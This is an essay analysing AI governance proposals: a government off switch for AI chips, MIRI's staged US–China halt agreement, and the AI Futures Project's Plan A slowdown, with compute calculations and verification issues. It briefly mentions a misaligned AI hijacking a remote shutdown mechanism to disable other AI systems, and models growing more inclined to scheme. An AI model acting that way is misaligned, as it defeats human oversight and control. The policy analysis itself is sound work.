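The Chip Security Act comes closest of the three to an off switch, but it would track only exported chips, not those in American data centres or those made by Chinese companies. A written statement is also weak evidence of where a chip is. The other two bills could keep more frontier AI in places where the United States could stop it. But they also give China a reason to build a separate chip industry, which American tracking rules would not cover, and make China less likely to admit inspectors.

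### Controlling data centres

Inspectors could monitor chips more easily if companies kept them in a few declared places. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website for the MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give countries 120 days to move all clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. The largest data centres are hard to hide, so much of the work would be finding smaller clusters and separating AI chips from other computers, some of them on military bases.

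Clusters below the limit could stay where they were. At the rate given earlier, 16 H100s would take about 52 years to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. But if better algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, then after a little under four years the same cluster could get the same result from one year of training. Governments would then have to lower the limit or restrict research on algorithms. Barnett and colleagues suggest restricting research by tracking key researchers and monitoring their computers, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

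Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can turn them off, limit the connections between them, or use outside measurements to work out what kind of job they are running. A complete shutdown is the simplest option, but it would cut off everyone who uses existing models, so governments might hesitate to do it except in an extreme emergency.

A more selective switch would stop training but let companies keep serving customers. Chips that can run models but cannot train them efficiently would help, though they would not stop a model that can already do dangerous research. To stop such research, inspectors would have to know what the model was doing. Detailed logs of computing jobs, like those proposed for company compute disclosures, could provide some of this information, but a company might falsify them. Secure hardware that could enforce rules on each chip was at the prototype stage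 or earlier when Barnett and colleagues assessed it.

### Controlling new chips

Advanced chip factories are large, expensive and few. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that one had closed. Barnett and colleagues therefore suggest a moratorium on making new AI chips, which avoids having to work out what existing chips are doing. But those chips would keep running, and better algorithms would continue to make them more useful.

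Governments could also let production continue but require a location check and a remote shutdown mechanism in each new chip. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that total AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had these controls from the start of such a period, they would cover about 90% of compute by the end. The other 10% would be the chips that existed at the start, which were already enough to train the frontier models of that time, so governments would still have to find them.

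The off switch would not be ready immediately, because engineers would first have to finish the controls and inspectors would need a way to check that they worked. A remote shutdown mechanism would also tempt hackers. Barnett and Scher suggest that a misaligned AI could use it to shut down other AI systems.

### Legal authority and emergencies

Governments also need the legal power to use the switch. Barnett and Scher leave many legal questions to future research, including whether an American president could halt AI development tomorrow and which agency would give the order. They suggest a first version might cover only the United States. That would be easier to set up than a treaty, but it could not stop a project in another country.

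Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because of fears about hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after the company promised more safeguards. Taking a product off the market is much easier than closing every data centre that might be running a stolen copy of it.

For an emergency like that, officials would need a chain of command, contacts in other countries and several independent ways to shut down each data centre. They could agree on these and practise using them within existing institutions, without waiting for new chips. They would also have to decide how much evidence to require, since responding to a false alarm could be very expensive and waiting too long could make a shutdown useless. Even a well-prepared government might not find every copy of a model that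 had spread to ordinary computers.

### Why both sides might accept it

Companies can keep training models while governments build an off switch. Alexander guesses that the chip rules in Plan A, which include a remote shutdown mechanism, would raise chip prices by a few percent. He points out that the price of computing power falls by about 30% a year anyway. Tracking chips also appeals to people who mainly want to keep them away from China. Democrat Elizabeth Warren supports all three chip bills, and Republican Jim Banks is the main champion of one.

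An off switch would also let opponents of a halt wait longer for evidence. In the earlier margin calculation, developers who could stop in one month could wait until tested capability reached a quarter of the danger level. On the same assumptions, if governments first had to spend two years negotiating and finding chips, they would have to begin at about one eight-hundredth of that level. Anyone who accepts that AI may become dangerous but wants to avoid stopping too early therefore has a strong reason to build the switch.

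Halt advocates would get the inspections and shutdown procedures that a lasting halt needs. They would also be ready if a serious incident suddenly changed public opinion. Without this preparation, governments might have to order a crude shutdown while still trying to find the AI chips.

### Why some halt advocates refuse

Halt advocates may fear that politicians will build the switch as a substitute for using it. In a footnote to the draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It advises against smaller steps that only keep open the option of stopping AI research. It calls the situation "already clearly out-of-hand" and says the danger is unlikely to become much clearer before it is too late. The footnote adds that MIRI's technical governance team is preparing proposals for governments that prefer such steps.

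Supporting a global halt is compatible with building an off switch first. MIRI holds that only a global halt is sufficient, but recommends starting with an off switch if a halt is politically impossible. A halt would need many of the same inspections, so setting them up first loses little time when no government is ready to stop. If governments were ready, delaying a halt to perfect the switch would be much harder to justify, because they could start by simply shutting down known data centres.

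Development also continues while the switch is being built. A company might publish the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime, and no later order to data centres could recall every copy. Halt advocates therefore have good reason to ask for limits on training or on the release of weights until the switch is ready. Opponents would then have to give up something immediately, so the proposal would appeal to them less.

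### Surveillance and the power to stop

Many critics of Plan A called its chip regulations an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replies that the regulations resemble American rules for addictive medicines. Factories and large buyers would register with the government and accept inspections, while most people would notice little. He estimates that the chip industry would go from average regulation to stricter regulation than about 95% of American industries.

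He also notes that the Trump administration adopted some chip controls in January 2026 with little public protest. The controls require chipmakers to check who their customers are, certify the physical security of the sites where the chips end up, and have an outside laboratory test them. This shows that governments can regulate AI chips without monitoring everyone's computer, though rules for a few large sellers and buyers are much less burdensome than a worldwide halt.

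Consumer devices are a harder case. Plan A estimates, according to Alexander, that secretly training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to use without anyone noticing. At current growth rates, production of consumer hardware would approach twice its present level in the mid-2030s. Plan A might then limit or tax production, or require chips to be redesigned so that they could not train AI. But AI and computer graphics rely on much of the same arithmetic, so a redesign could make home computers worse at other tasks.

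Controls on research raise a more serious objection. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a critique of proposals to restrict AI, accepts that limiting hardware is the most feasible way to do so without severely violating individual rights. But it argues, much as Carlsmith does, that limits on software and publication would require surveillance of engineers and researchers. Alexander's comparison with medicine factories does not answer this objection.

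An off switch also gives great power to whoever controls it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a government could abuse this power, but they think a treaty with equal rules for every member carries less risk of authoritarian rule than a race that leaves one country with superintelligence. This is a good argument against the race, but a weaker one against an open market in which many companies have similar models. In their own table, Barnett and Scher rate both the light touch and the off switch as medium for lock-in.

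Opponents may also suspect that once governments have paid for inspectors and a shutdown system, they will find a reason to use them. They have some grounds for this, since MIRI wants the switch mainly because it wants a halt. A law could make early or careless use less likely by specifying the evidence required and giving the decision to people who don't run the system. The law could not bind a future legislature that wanted a halt, but such a legislature could build a switch even if none already existed.

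### Dividing control among states

Several governments could share control so that none could misuse the switch alone. Their voting rule would have to balance the risk of false alarms against the risk of missed emergencies. In the following illustration, each government votes independently, choosing to stop AI in 5% of false alarms and 80% of real emergencies.

| Rule | Chance of stopping in a false alarm | Chance of failing to stop in a real emergency |
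|---|---|---|
| Either of two states can stop AI | 10% | 4% |
| Both of two states must agree | 0.25% | 36% |
| All five of five states must agree | Almost none | 67% |
| Eight of fifteen states must agree | Almost none | 0.4% |

Plan A would eventually use software on the chips to let either the United States or China halt work in the data centres at any time. Until the software was ready, the plan would rely on cruder shutdown mechanisms. Neither country would need to persuade the other that a project was dangerous before halting it. However, one could threaten to stop the other's chips during an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan. The threat would be less tempting if any halt automatically applied to both countries' chips.

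Barnett and Scher also suggest that the UN Security Council might hold the switch, but it has a problem similar to the one in the third row. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so one of them could protect its own dangerous project.

The If Anyone Builds It draft instead creates a council of fifteen, with seats for the same five countries and ten elected members. It would decide most matters by majority vote, with no veto. This is closest to the last row of the table, which looks best, but governments seldom decide independently. If most members followed either Washington or Beijing, the council would behave more like two voters than fifteen. The quorum would be ten, so six members could change the limits on training. The United States and China are unlikely to give that power to six other countries, at least while they own most of the chips.

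The draft also lets the agency's head change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A similar time limit on every use of the switch would reassure opponents that a temporary stop could not become permanent by default. Advocates of a halt would probably object, because development would then resume whenever the council failed to agree, even if nobody had shown that it was safe.

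## A staged international agreement to halt

Under MIRI's proposed international agreement, which some people call Plan S, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general AI until people knew how to build superintelligence safely. That might take decades. The proposal is one of the strictest from halt advocates, but it includes several concessions. People could keep using existing AI models, companies could still develop narrow products such as medical software, and governments would introduce the halt in stages and could eventually end it.

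Scher and colleagues published the agreement in November 2025 as fifteen draft articles with a commentary. They accept that no major government would sign it yet, and offer it as a goal for negotiators.

### From a joint declaration to a halt

Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they present as one possible route and not as a recommendation:

1. Foundations: the American and Chinese leaders jointly rule out certain uses of AI. For example, neither country would be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Each starts tracking its own chips and research, and both begin work on methods of inspection.
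2. Transparency: the two governments set up secure lines between senior officials. Once a year, they tell each other in confidence what their most important AI systems can do and where their data centres are. They also give notice of major training runs. Other countries begin to disclose information voluntarily.
3. Commitments: the two governments negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test whether inspectors can verify them.
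4. Halt: the agreement takes effect and more countries join.
5. Preparation: researchers work on alignment, while governments deal with misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Resumption: governments put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence under continued supervision.

Each of the early stages produces something that the next one needs. A government that has tracked its own chips has something to disclose, the disclosures give inspectors a list to check, and the tests show whether a limit on training could be enforced. But no deadline or trigger obliges anyone to move to the next stage. The scheme relies on growing political will, which MIRI thinks could come from an alarming crisis, a surge in public support or a better understanding of the danger among politicians.

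Halt advocates have reason to worry that governments could stay at the second stage for years, satisfied with their openness, while companies trained more dangerous models. The 1991 treaty to cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals took nine years of intermittent negotiation. MIRI chose its training limits assuming that the agreement would take effect between November 2026 and November 2027, one to two years after publication. Three stages of diplomacy are unlikely to fit into that time unless a crisis speeds them up.

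### What people could still do

The agreement limits how much compute can be used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what the model will be able to do.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with a few exemptions |
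| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, forbidden above 10^23 |
| Owning a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

A developer that needed approval would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, and officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The coalition could grant exemptions for work such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology. It would presume that anyone who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so the burden of proof would fall on the developer, as PauseAI wants.

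The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, so the rule would affect many start-ups and some universities as well as the largest companies. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Such a lab could keep its chips, but if it bought a few more, it would have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

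MIRI accepts that the frontier models of 2025 were not dangerous in the relevant sense, even though training them took far more compute than its limit of 10^24 FLOP. It argues for a limit this low because nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence, and because better algorithms would make a run of that size more powerful by the time the agreement began. It also admits that the limit is a gamble and might be too high. The limit makes more sense as a very large safety margin than as a ban on models that everyone agrees are safe, which is how it will look to an opponent of a halt.

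Whether people could keep existing AI, as promised, also depends on when governments sign. Inspectors would have to confirm that chips were running old models and not training new ones, and owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check. These checks seemed enough in August 2025, when models appeared unable to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model can automate a large part of AI research, governments will have to control its use as well as its training. Amodei says AI models have since started to speed up the development of their successors. An agreement signed in 2027 might therefore have to keep the best models away from AI research, or withdraw some of them.

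### Sixteen chips against a frontier training run

A simple calculation shows why the limit on clusters is so low. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision that developers now use for training. If a training run uses half of that capacity, sixteen chips do:

16 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second

At that speed, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in about two years. A large training run of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take them about 1,000 years. (The earlier figure of 52 years for 10^25 FLOP assumed that the chips worked at less than half this speed. Here it would take about 20.)

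The owner of a hidden cluster would thus need a long time to break the upper limit. With 64 chips, it would take only six months, so a looser limit on clusters would offer much less protection. A hundred separate clusters of 16 chips could break it in a week if they could train a model together over the internet. The agreement would forbid owners to link their clusters in this way and restrict research on how to do it. In a 2026 workshop paper, MIRI's researchers also studied how far such distributed training threatens limits on compute.

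Better algorithms would weaken all these limits. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is close to the eight-month halving that Carlsmith cites. A month after they published the agreement, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that it falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that such estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

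The next table shows how long it would take for smaller runs to match the large run of 2025 if progress continued at each rate.

| Yearly reduction in the compute needed | Until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Until 16 H100s can do it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |

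These rates describe how quickly developers catch up with what another developer has already achieved, so the table gives no estimate of when a small cluster might produce superintelligence. But it shows that fixed limits would be of little use in a halt lasting decades.

Officials could keep lowering the limits instead. Even at the slowest rate in the table, a limit of sixteen H100s would have to fall below two after two years. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would cover ordinary computers after about three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that the coalition has to slow improvements in algorithms.

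### Restricting research

The agreement would restrict research that could make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover decentralised training and improvements to AI chips. Officials would supervise or ban each topic, and no member state could fund, host, teach or publish banned work. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, which would make it harder to benefit from a secret discovery.

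Scher and colleagues worry about sudden breakthroughs as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could come with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that limits on compute would not affect it.

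*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to deal with data as well as compute and algorithms. Epoch AI offers some support for this, suggesting that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Other evidence favors a lighter ban. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that remains true, limits on chips would slow the most important research without anyone having to question the researchers. Small improvements and ideas that need no large experiments could still accumulate.

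Governments would enforce the ban mostly by tracking people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

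The boundary of the ban is still vague. Suppose hospital researchers who are training a model to read scans discover a method that halves the compute needed for any AI model. Their project is legal, but they may not be allowed to publish the method. Under the agreement, they would report it through a secure channel, and officials would keep it from spreading. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when private researchers discover it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech, and a ban on publishing mathematics with so many peaceful uses would be harder to defend.

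Officials from the member states would decide what the ban covered and could change it later. Researchers could ask them for a ruling. MIRI favors this flexibility because a fixed definition would encourage people to invent methods just outside it. That is a fair point, but a government would be signing a ban without knowing what it covered. Negotiators could at least agree on a list of clear examples and a right of appeal.

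Another objection, which applies to any halt, is that the ban would slow the safety research needed to end it, including research that capable models might do themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that the first AI systems able to do this research may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and that people may not be able to trust them. More capable systems would be more likely to succeed, but would be more dangerous to build.

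The agreement leaves safety researchers more room than this objection suggests. They could study any existing model they had access to and train it further with up to 10^23 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100s about ten weeks. They could ask for an exemption to go further, but the draft mentions exemptions for "safety evaluations", which cover much less than safety research. A method that made models both safer and more useful could also fall under the ban. Larsen and Dean faced the same problem in deciding which research their compute cap should cover, but the penalty in their proposal was a smaller share of a company's chips, while under the agreement it could be prison.

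### Two governments in charge

The draft agreement on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave the final say to a council of fifteen countries. Scher and colleagues give it to an Executive Council that would start with only the United States and China and could later admit other members. A technical body would handle inspections and propose changes to the limits, but either government could veto its decisions. Giving these two countries control is more realistic, because neither is likely to let smaller countries decide what it may do with its chips. But the two rivals would also be asking every other country to accept rules they wrote.

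Inspectors from either the United States or China could block a training run, and either government could stop the council from raising the limits, so the halt would continue unless both wanted to relax it. But both governments would also have to approve any challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place where someone suspects cheating, so each could block inspections of its own country's data centres.

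If both agreed, the inspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search anyone who left. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

Both governments would also use satellites and their intelligence services to look for cheating, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If one government refused an inspection, the other would probably treat the refusal as evidence of cheating. It could then act on its own, but inspections are supposed to settle suspicions before that happens. A better rule might be that an inspection goes ahead unless both governments object, though each would then have to risk letting its rival see some of its secret facilities.

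### Countries that do not join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both halted, they might gain a couple of years before another country caught up, far less than the decades Scher and colleagues want. The coalition therefore has to include or restrain everyone else who could build advanced AI.

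In a post from November 2025, MIRI explains how countries outside the agreement could undermine it without building superintelligence themselves. They could offer jobs to researchers whose work had become illegal at home, or host secret projects for member states. Their companies could sell better AI services than the coalition's companies, and the coalition's companies would then press their own governments to leave.

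The main incentive to join is access to chips. Members could buy AI chips under supervision and use the coalition's computers, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Countries outside the coalition would get neither chips nor the machines to make them, and members could refuse to import their AI services. Members would forbid their citizens to help with banned research anywhere in the world. Since a handful of companies in a few countries control the supply of advanced chips, MIRI expects the stock outside the coalition to shrink as old chips wear out.

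MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to make up for the shortage with better algorithms, but the time depends on how few it has. At the speed assumed above, a thousand H100s would need about 16 years to match the large run of 2025. If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, the same chips could match that run with one year of training after only two and a half years of progress. Progress would probably be slower once most of the world's researchers had stopped, but the coalition would still have to find quite small stocks of chips.

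If a country continued anyway, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and the Executive Council would review the attack. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition between former rivals who face a common threat.

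These threats might deter a small country that depends on trade with the coalition. They are much less credible against a nuclear power and would hardly work against the United States or China. People who doubt that superintelligence is dangerous will see a treaty that permits air strikes to prevent it as worse than the problem. Scher and colleagues answer that countries would defend themselves against the threat of superintelligence with or without a treaty, and that clear rules make war by mistake less likely. This argument is persuasive only if governments already believe that superintelligence is a threat.

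### How the halt could end

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for allowing development to resume:

- researchers have successfully solved alignment problems for years;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to do the work.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power before development resumes. A record of success over several years is easier to check than the "provably safe AI" that PauseAI sometimes asks for. But these conditions appear in the commentary, and the articles do not oblige anyone to apply them. In practice, development would resume when both governments agreed to raise the limits. Two impatient governments could do so against the advice of every alignment researcher, and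 a government that had fallen behind could prolong the halt to stop the other from gaining an advantage. Opponents and halt advocates would both be safer if the articles named an independent panel to judge the conditions and required the council to respond publicly to its findings. The agreement already provides for a review conference every three years, which would be a natural time to do this.

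A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large computing clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The remaining members could still use force if it then tried to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to race would be unlikely to surrender its chips before leaving. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

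A longer halt also has more chances to fail. An agreement with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have a 74% chance of surviving ten years but only a 40% chance of surviving thirty. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last decades because nobody knows how difficult alignment will be, but they think even five years could greatly reduce the risk. They also accept that leaders might one day have to choose between building superintelligence themselves and letting a secret project build it first.

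Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their AI chips because people would otherwise lose the benefits of existing AI. This makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous, since a government that broke it could start training almost immediately. If the coalition destroyed the chips and closed the factories, such a government might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Of their concessions, this is probably the most valuable to opponents of a halt and the riskiest for its supporters.

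### Where opponents would stop

Most opponents of a halt could accept the first stage, which restricts some uses of AI but no training. Many could accept the second, although companies and armed forces would dislike telling a rival where their data centres are. People who dismiss the risk of extinction from AI still have reason to want fewer cyberattacks and fewer surprises from China. They could also support the third stage's tests of inspection methods, for the same reasons they might support an off switch.

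Some supporters would begin to leave when negotiators turned to binding limits, and most of them would be gone by the fourth stage. That stage would require companies to stop training frontier models even without new evidence of danger, and would limit training runs to about 1/500 the size of a large run in 2025. The research ban would drive away some people who could tolerate a limit on training, including many who work on AI safety.

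Governments might keep more of them by negotiating the fourth stage in full but bringing it into force only after an agreed trigger, such as a failed capability test. Governments could also set the first limit near the size of current frontier training runs and lower it if algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues would object to both changes, because a model that can already automate AI research is much harder to control than one nobody has trained. Opponents who accept the need for inspections but want AI to keep advancing may prefer the slowdown in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

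## A verified slowdown between the United States and China

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a deal called Plan A, under which AI keeps advancing while the United States and China inspect each other's data centres. The project presents the deal as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's six authors, told reporters that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over about a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

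The scenario makes the generous assumption that American leaders choose wisely throughout. It assumes that every other government follows its own interests and cheats when that is to its advantage. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes the plan at length in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

### The stages of the deal

1. In 2029, the two governments reach an agreement. They declare their computing capacity and stop all new training runs for about a year, while people go on using existing models.
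2. They take joint control of new AI chips. The governments order the companies that design and make them to supply licensed customers only, and inspectors from both countries check the deliveries.
3. They trace existing chips through power use and sales records, then move them to licensed data centres that the other country can inspect. Engineers would need a year or two to finish the monitoring equipment.
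4. AI companies publish their algorithms and training code but keep their models' weights secret.
5. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the new models.
6. In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the ceiling once AI matches the most brilliant people. For about five years, vast numbers of these models work on alignment and on most of humanity's other problems.
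7. Around 2040, when experts are very confident that the AIs share human aims, governments give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make everyday policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

Safety during the long stop depends on confining the AIs to guarded data centres and watching what they do, because they may not be trustworthy.

Alexander stresses that the dates could move. If the AIs of 2040 advised waiting until 2100 to build superintelligence, he would wait.

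### Why companies would publish their research

AI companies race partly because a secret method gives them an advantage. If they had to publish their methods, rivals could copy each discovery, and a newcomer with enough money for chips could catch up. Dozens of companies in many countries might then reach the frontier, which would make it harder for any one of them to seize power. Outside experts could also see how companies train their models and warn regulators about dangerous methods.

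Publication would help secret projects too. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's authors gives rough estimates of the trade-off.

| Level of openness | Share of AI progress that a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish all algorithms and training code | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
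| Isolated auditors release almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

The author prefers full publication because regulators would then make better decisions. To limit what leaks, the plan calls for most progress to come from adding chips, which inspectors can count, and for regulators to hold back new algorithms.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and has more faith in their ability to control chips and factories. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a dataset that seems only to make its chatbot more pleasant to use, though academics suspect that it also makes the model smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. Later tests suggest that the models may have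 become more inclined to scheme, and the president would have to threaten other leaders to reverse the change.

The scenario also contains no formal way to settle disputes. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators see no problem, American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that countries normally sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by raw power. One of the plan's authors replied that an improvised process would still be better than today's race, and invited critics to suggest a better one. A simple improvement would be to suspend a disputed method until both countries' regulators approve it. Either government could abuse this rule to hold the other back, but both would at least know the rule before signing.

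### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A, the world would have far more AI chips by the mid-2030s than it has now. If the deal collapsed, both countries could use these chips, which the authors call "dry tinder", to race faster than before.

Their remedy is to build new data centres where the rival could easily capture them. China would build its new ones in Canada, and the United States would build in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move in on the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The United States would do the same in Mongolia. Each country would then fall back on a smaller reserve of chips. The two countries would set the sizes of these reserves in advance to reflect the balance of power before the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another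 option, in which each country holds kill switches for the other's chips.

The name recalls mutually assured destruction, in which a nuclear power does not attack because its enemy would strike back. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the same logic would keep the data centres standing, but the plan needs the opposite. If the United States broke the deal, China could trigger the destruction of both countries' data centres, which would immediately do enormous harm to its own citizens, or keep its chips and race. Destroying the data centres would not let China catch up either, because the United States would already have pulled ahead and could copy its models to safety first.

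Putting the data centres near the rival deals with part of this problem, because a government has a good reason to destroy its chips if the rival is about to seize them. But a country might break the deal by training a forbidden model, without sending soldiers, and the other government would then face the choice Davidson describes. An automatic trigger would remove that choice, but a false alarm could wreck both economies.

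False alarms are a particular worry because the evidence would be hard to interpret. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but the critique of the deal points out that the equivalent warning for AI might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. It adds that a country less dependent on AI could benefit from destroying everyone's chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Why the authors would not go slower

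Alexander favors speed mainly because agreements break down over time. The treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its part in the last one in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also worries about hidden chips, and about hardware and algorithms improving until inspectors could no longer find every computer that mattered. A long delay would also leave people exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help prevent. He concludes that the two countries should finish within a decade or two.

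*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown deal has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the plan, puts the risk in the first five years at 35 to 40%. These figures imply a risk of about 9% a year for the first five years and 4% a year over the next five. If the risk then stayed at 4%, a deal would have only about a 20% chance of lasting thirty years. These are informed guesses by people who favour the faster plan, but even if the risks were half as high, it would still be necessary to plan for failure.

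### What hidden chips could do

Alexander reports an estimate that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox similarly put about 99% of the relevant computing power in large data centres that countries could declare. One Plan A author's median estimate is that a competent Chinese project could divert 0.5% of the world's total.

The world has so many chips that even a small share of them is a large number. The table uses a round, illustrative total of 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide and the same chip speed as the earlier calculation for sixteen H100s.

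| Share hidden | H100-equivalents | Time to repeat a large training run of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 58 days |
| 1.5% | 300,000 | 19 days |

If the world stock of chips were twice as large, each run would take half as long. A secret project could therefore train a model like the best of 2025 in weeks, provided it could power and connect its chips without anyone noticing.

Reaching superintelligence first would be much harder. With 1.5% of the world's chips, a secret project could do only as much computing in a year as the whole world does in five and a half days. If research speed were proportional to compute, the project would need 67 years to match one year of the world's progress. If speed rose only with the square root of compute, it would need about eight. Alexander's estimate of somewhat more than a decade is between the two, closer to the lower figure. The comparison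 is probably too reassuring, since no single company uses all the world's chips and a secret project could read everyone's published research. However, a commenter notes that most heavily used chips fail after about five years, and a secret project would struggle to replace them.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a roughly 20% chance that a secret project overtakes AI development under the deal or gets far enough to threaten the deal. That is a large risk to accept in a plan meant to prevent catastrophe, though it is smaller than the author's estimate of the risk that the deal breaks down. Hidden chips are also a reason against a long halt, because a secret project using them would have more time to catch up while the frontier isn't advancing.

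### Whether to slow down or halt

Supporters of Plan A and of Plan S, the halt that MIRI proposes, both want the United States and China to track chips, inspect data centres and stop the AI race. They disagree about what should happen next.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | Stops for about a year, then resumes under a rising ceiling | Stops until both governments agree to resume |
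| Algorithms | Companies publish them | Governments restrict research on them |
| Chips | Countries build many more and prepare to destroy them | Countries keep a monitored stock |
| Safety research | Mostly by AIs close to top human level | Mostly by people, using existing models |
| Superintelligence | About 2040 | Perhaps decades from now |

One Plan A co-author wrote that a halt "might even be better than Plan A". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the co-authors' explanation of how to choose between the two. A halt makes more sense to someone who expects the deal to hold and doubts that stronger AI would help safety research much. Plan A makes more sense if the deal is fragile and stronger AI would be both useful and safe.

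People on both sides debated these questions in the discussion under MIRI's report. One defender of Plan A argued mainly that the deal might not last. This person's group had run several wargames in which such agreements often broke down. Players in a wargame can reveal weaknesses that a drafter has missed, but the number of failures depends on the rules and the players, so the results are weak evidence of the actual odds.

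Lifland argues that an early collapse would waste less under Plan A. If the deal failed after three years, researchers would already have had three years of help from improving AIs, whereas a halt would mostly have given them more time. He also suspects that better AI would help keep the deal together, though he is not confident. Supporters of a halt reply that a collapse would be far worse if AI were already close to a dangerous level. They also think a complete stop is a clear limit that governments can defend, while they would be tempted to push a changing limit a little higher.

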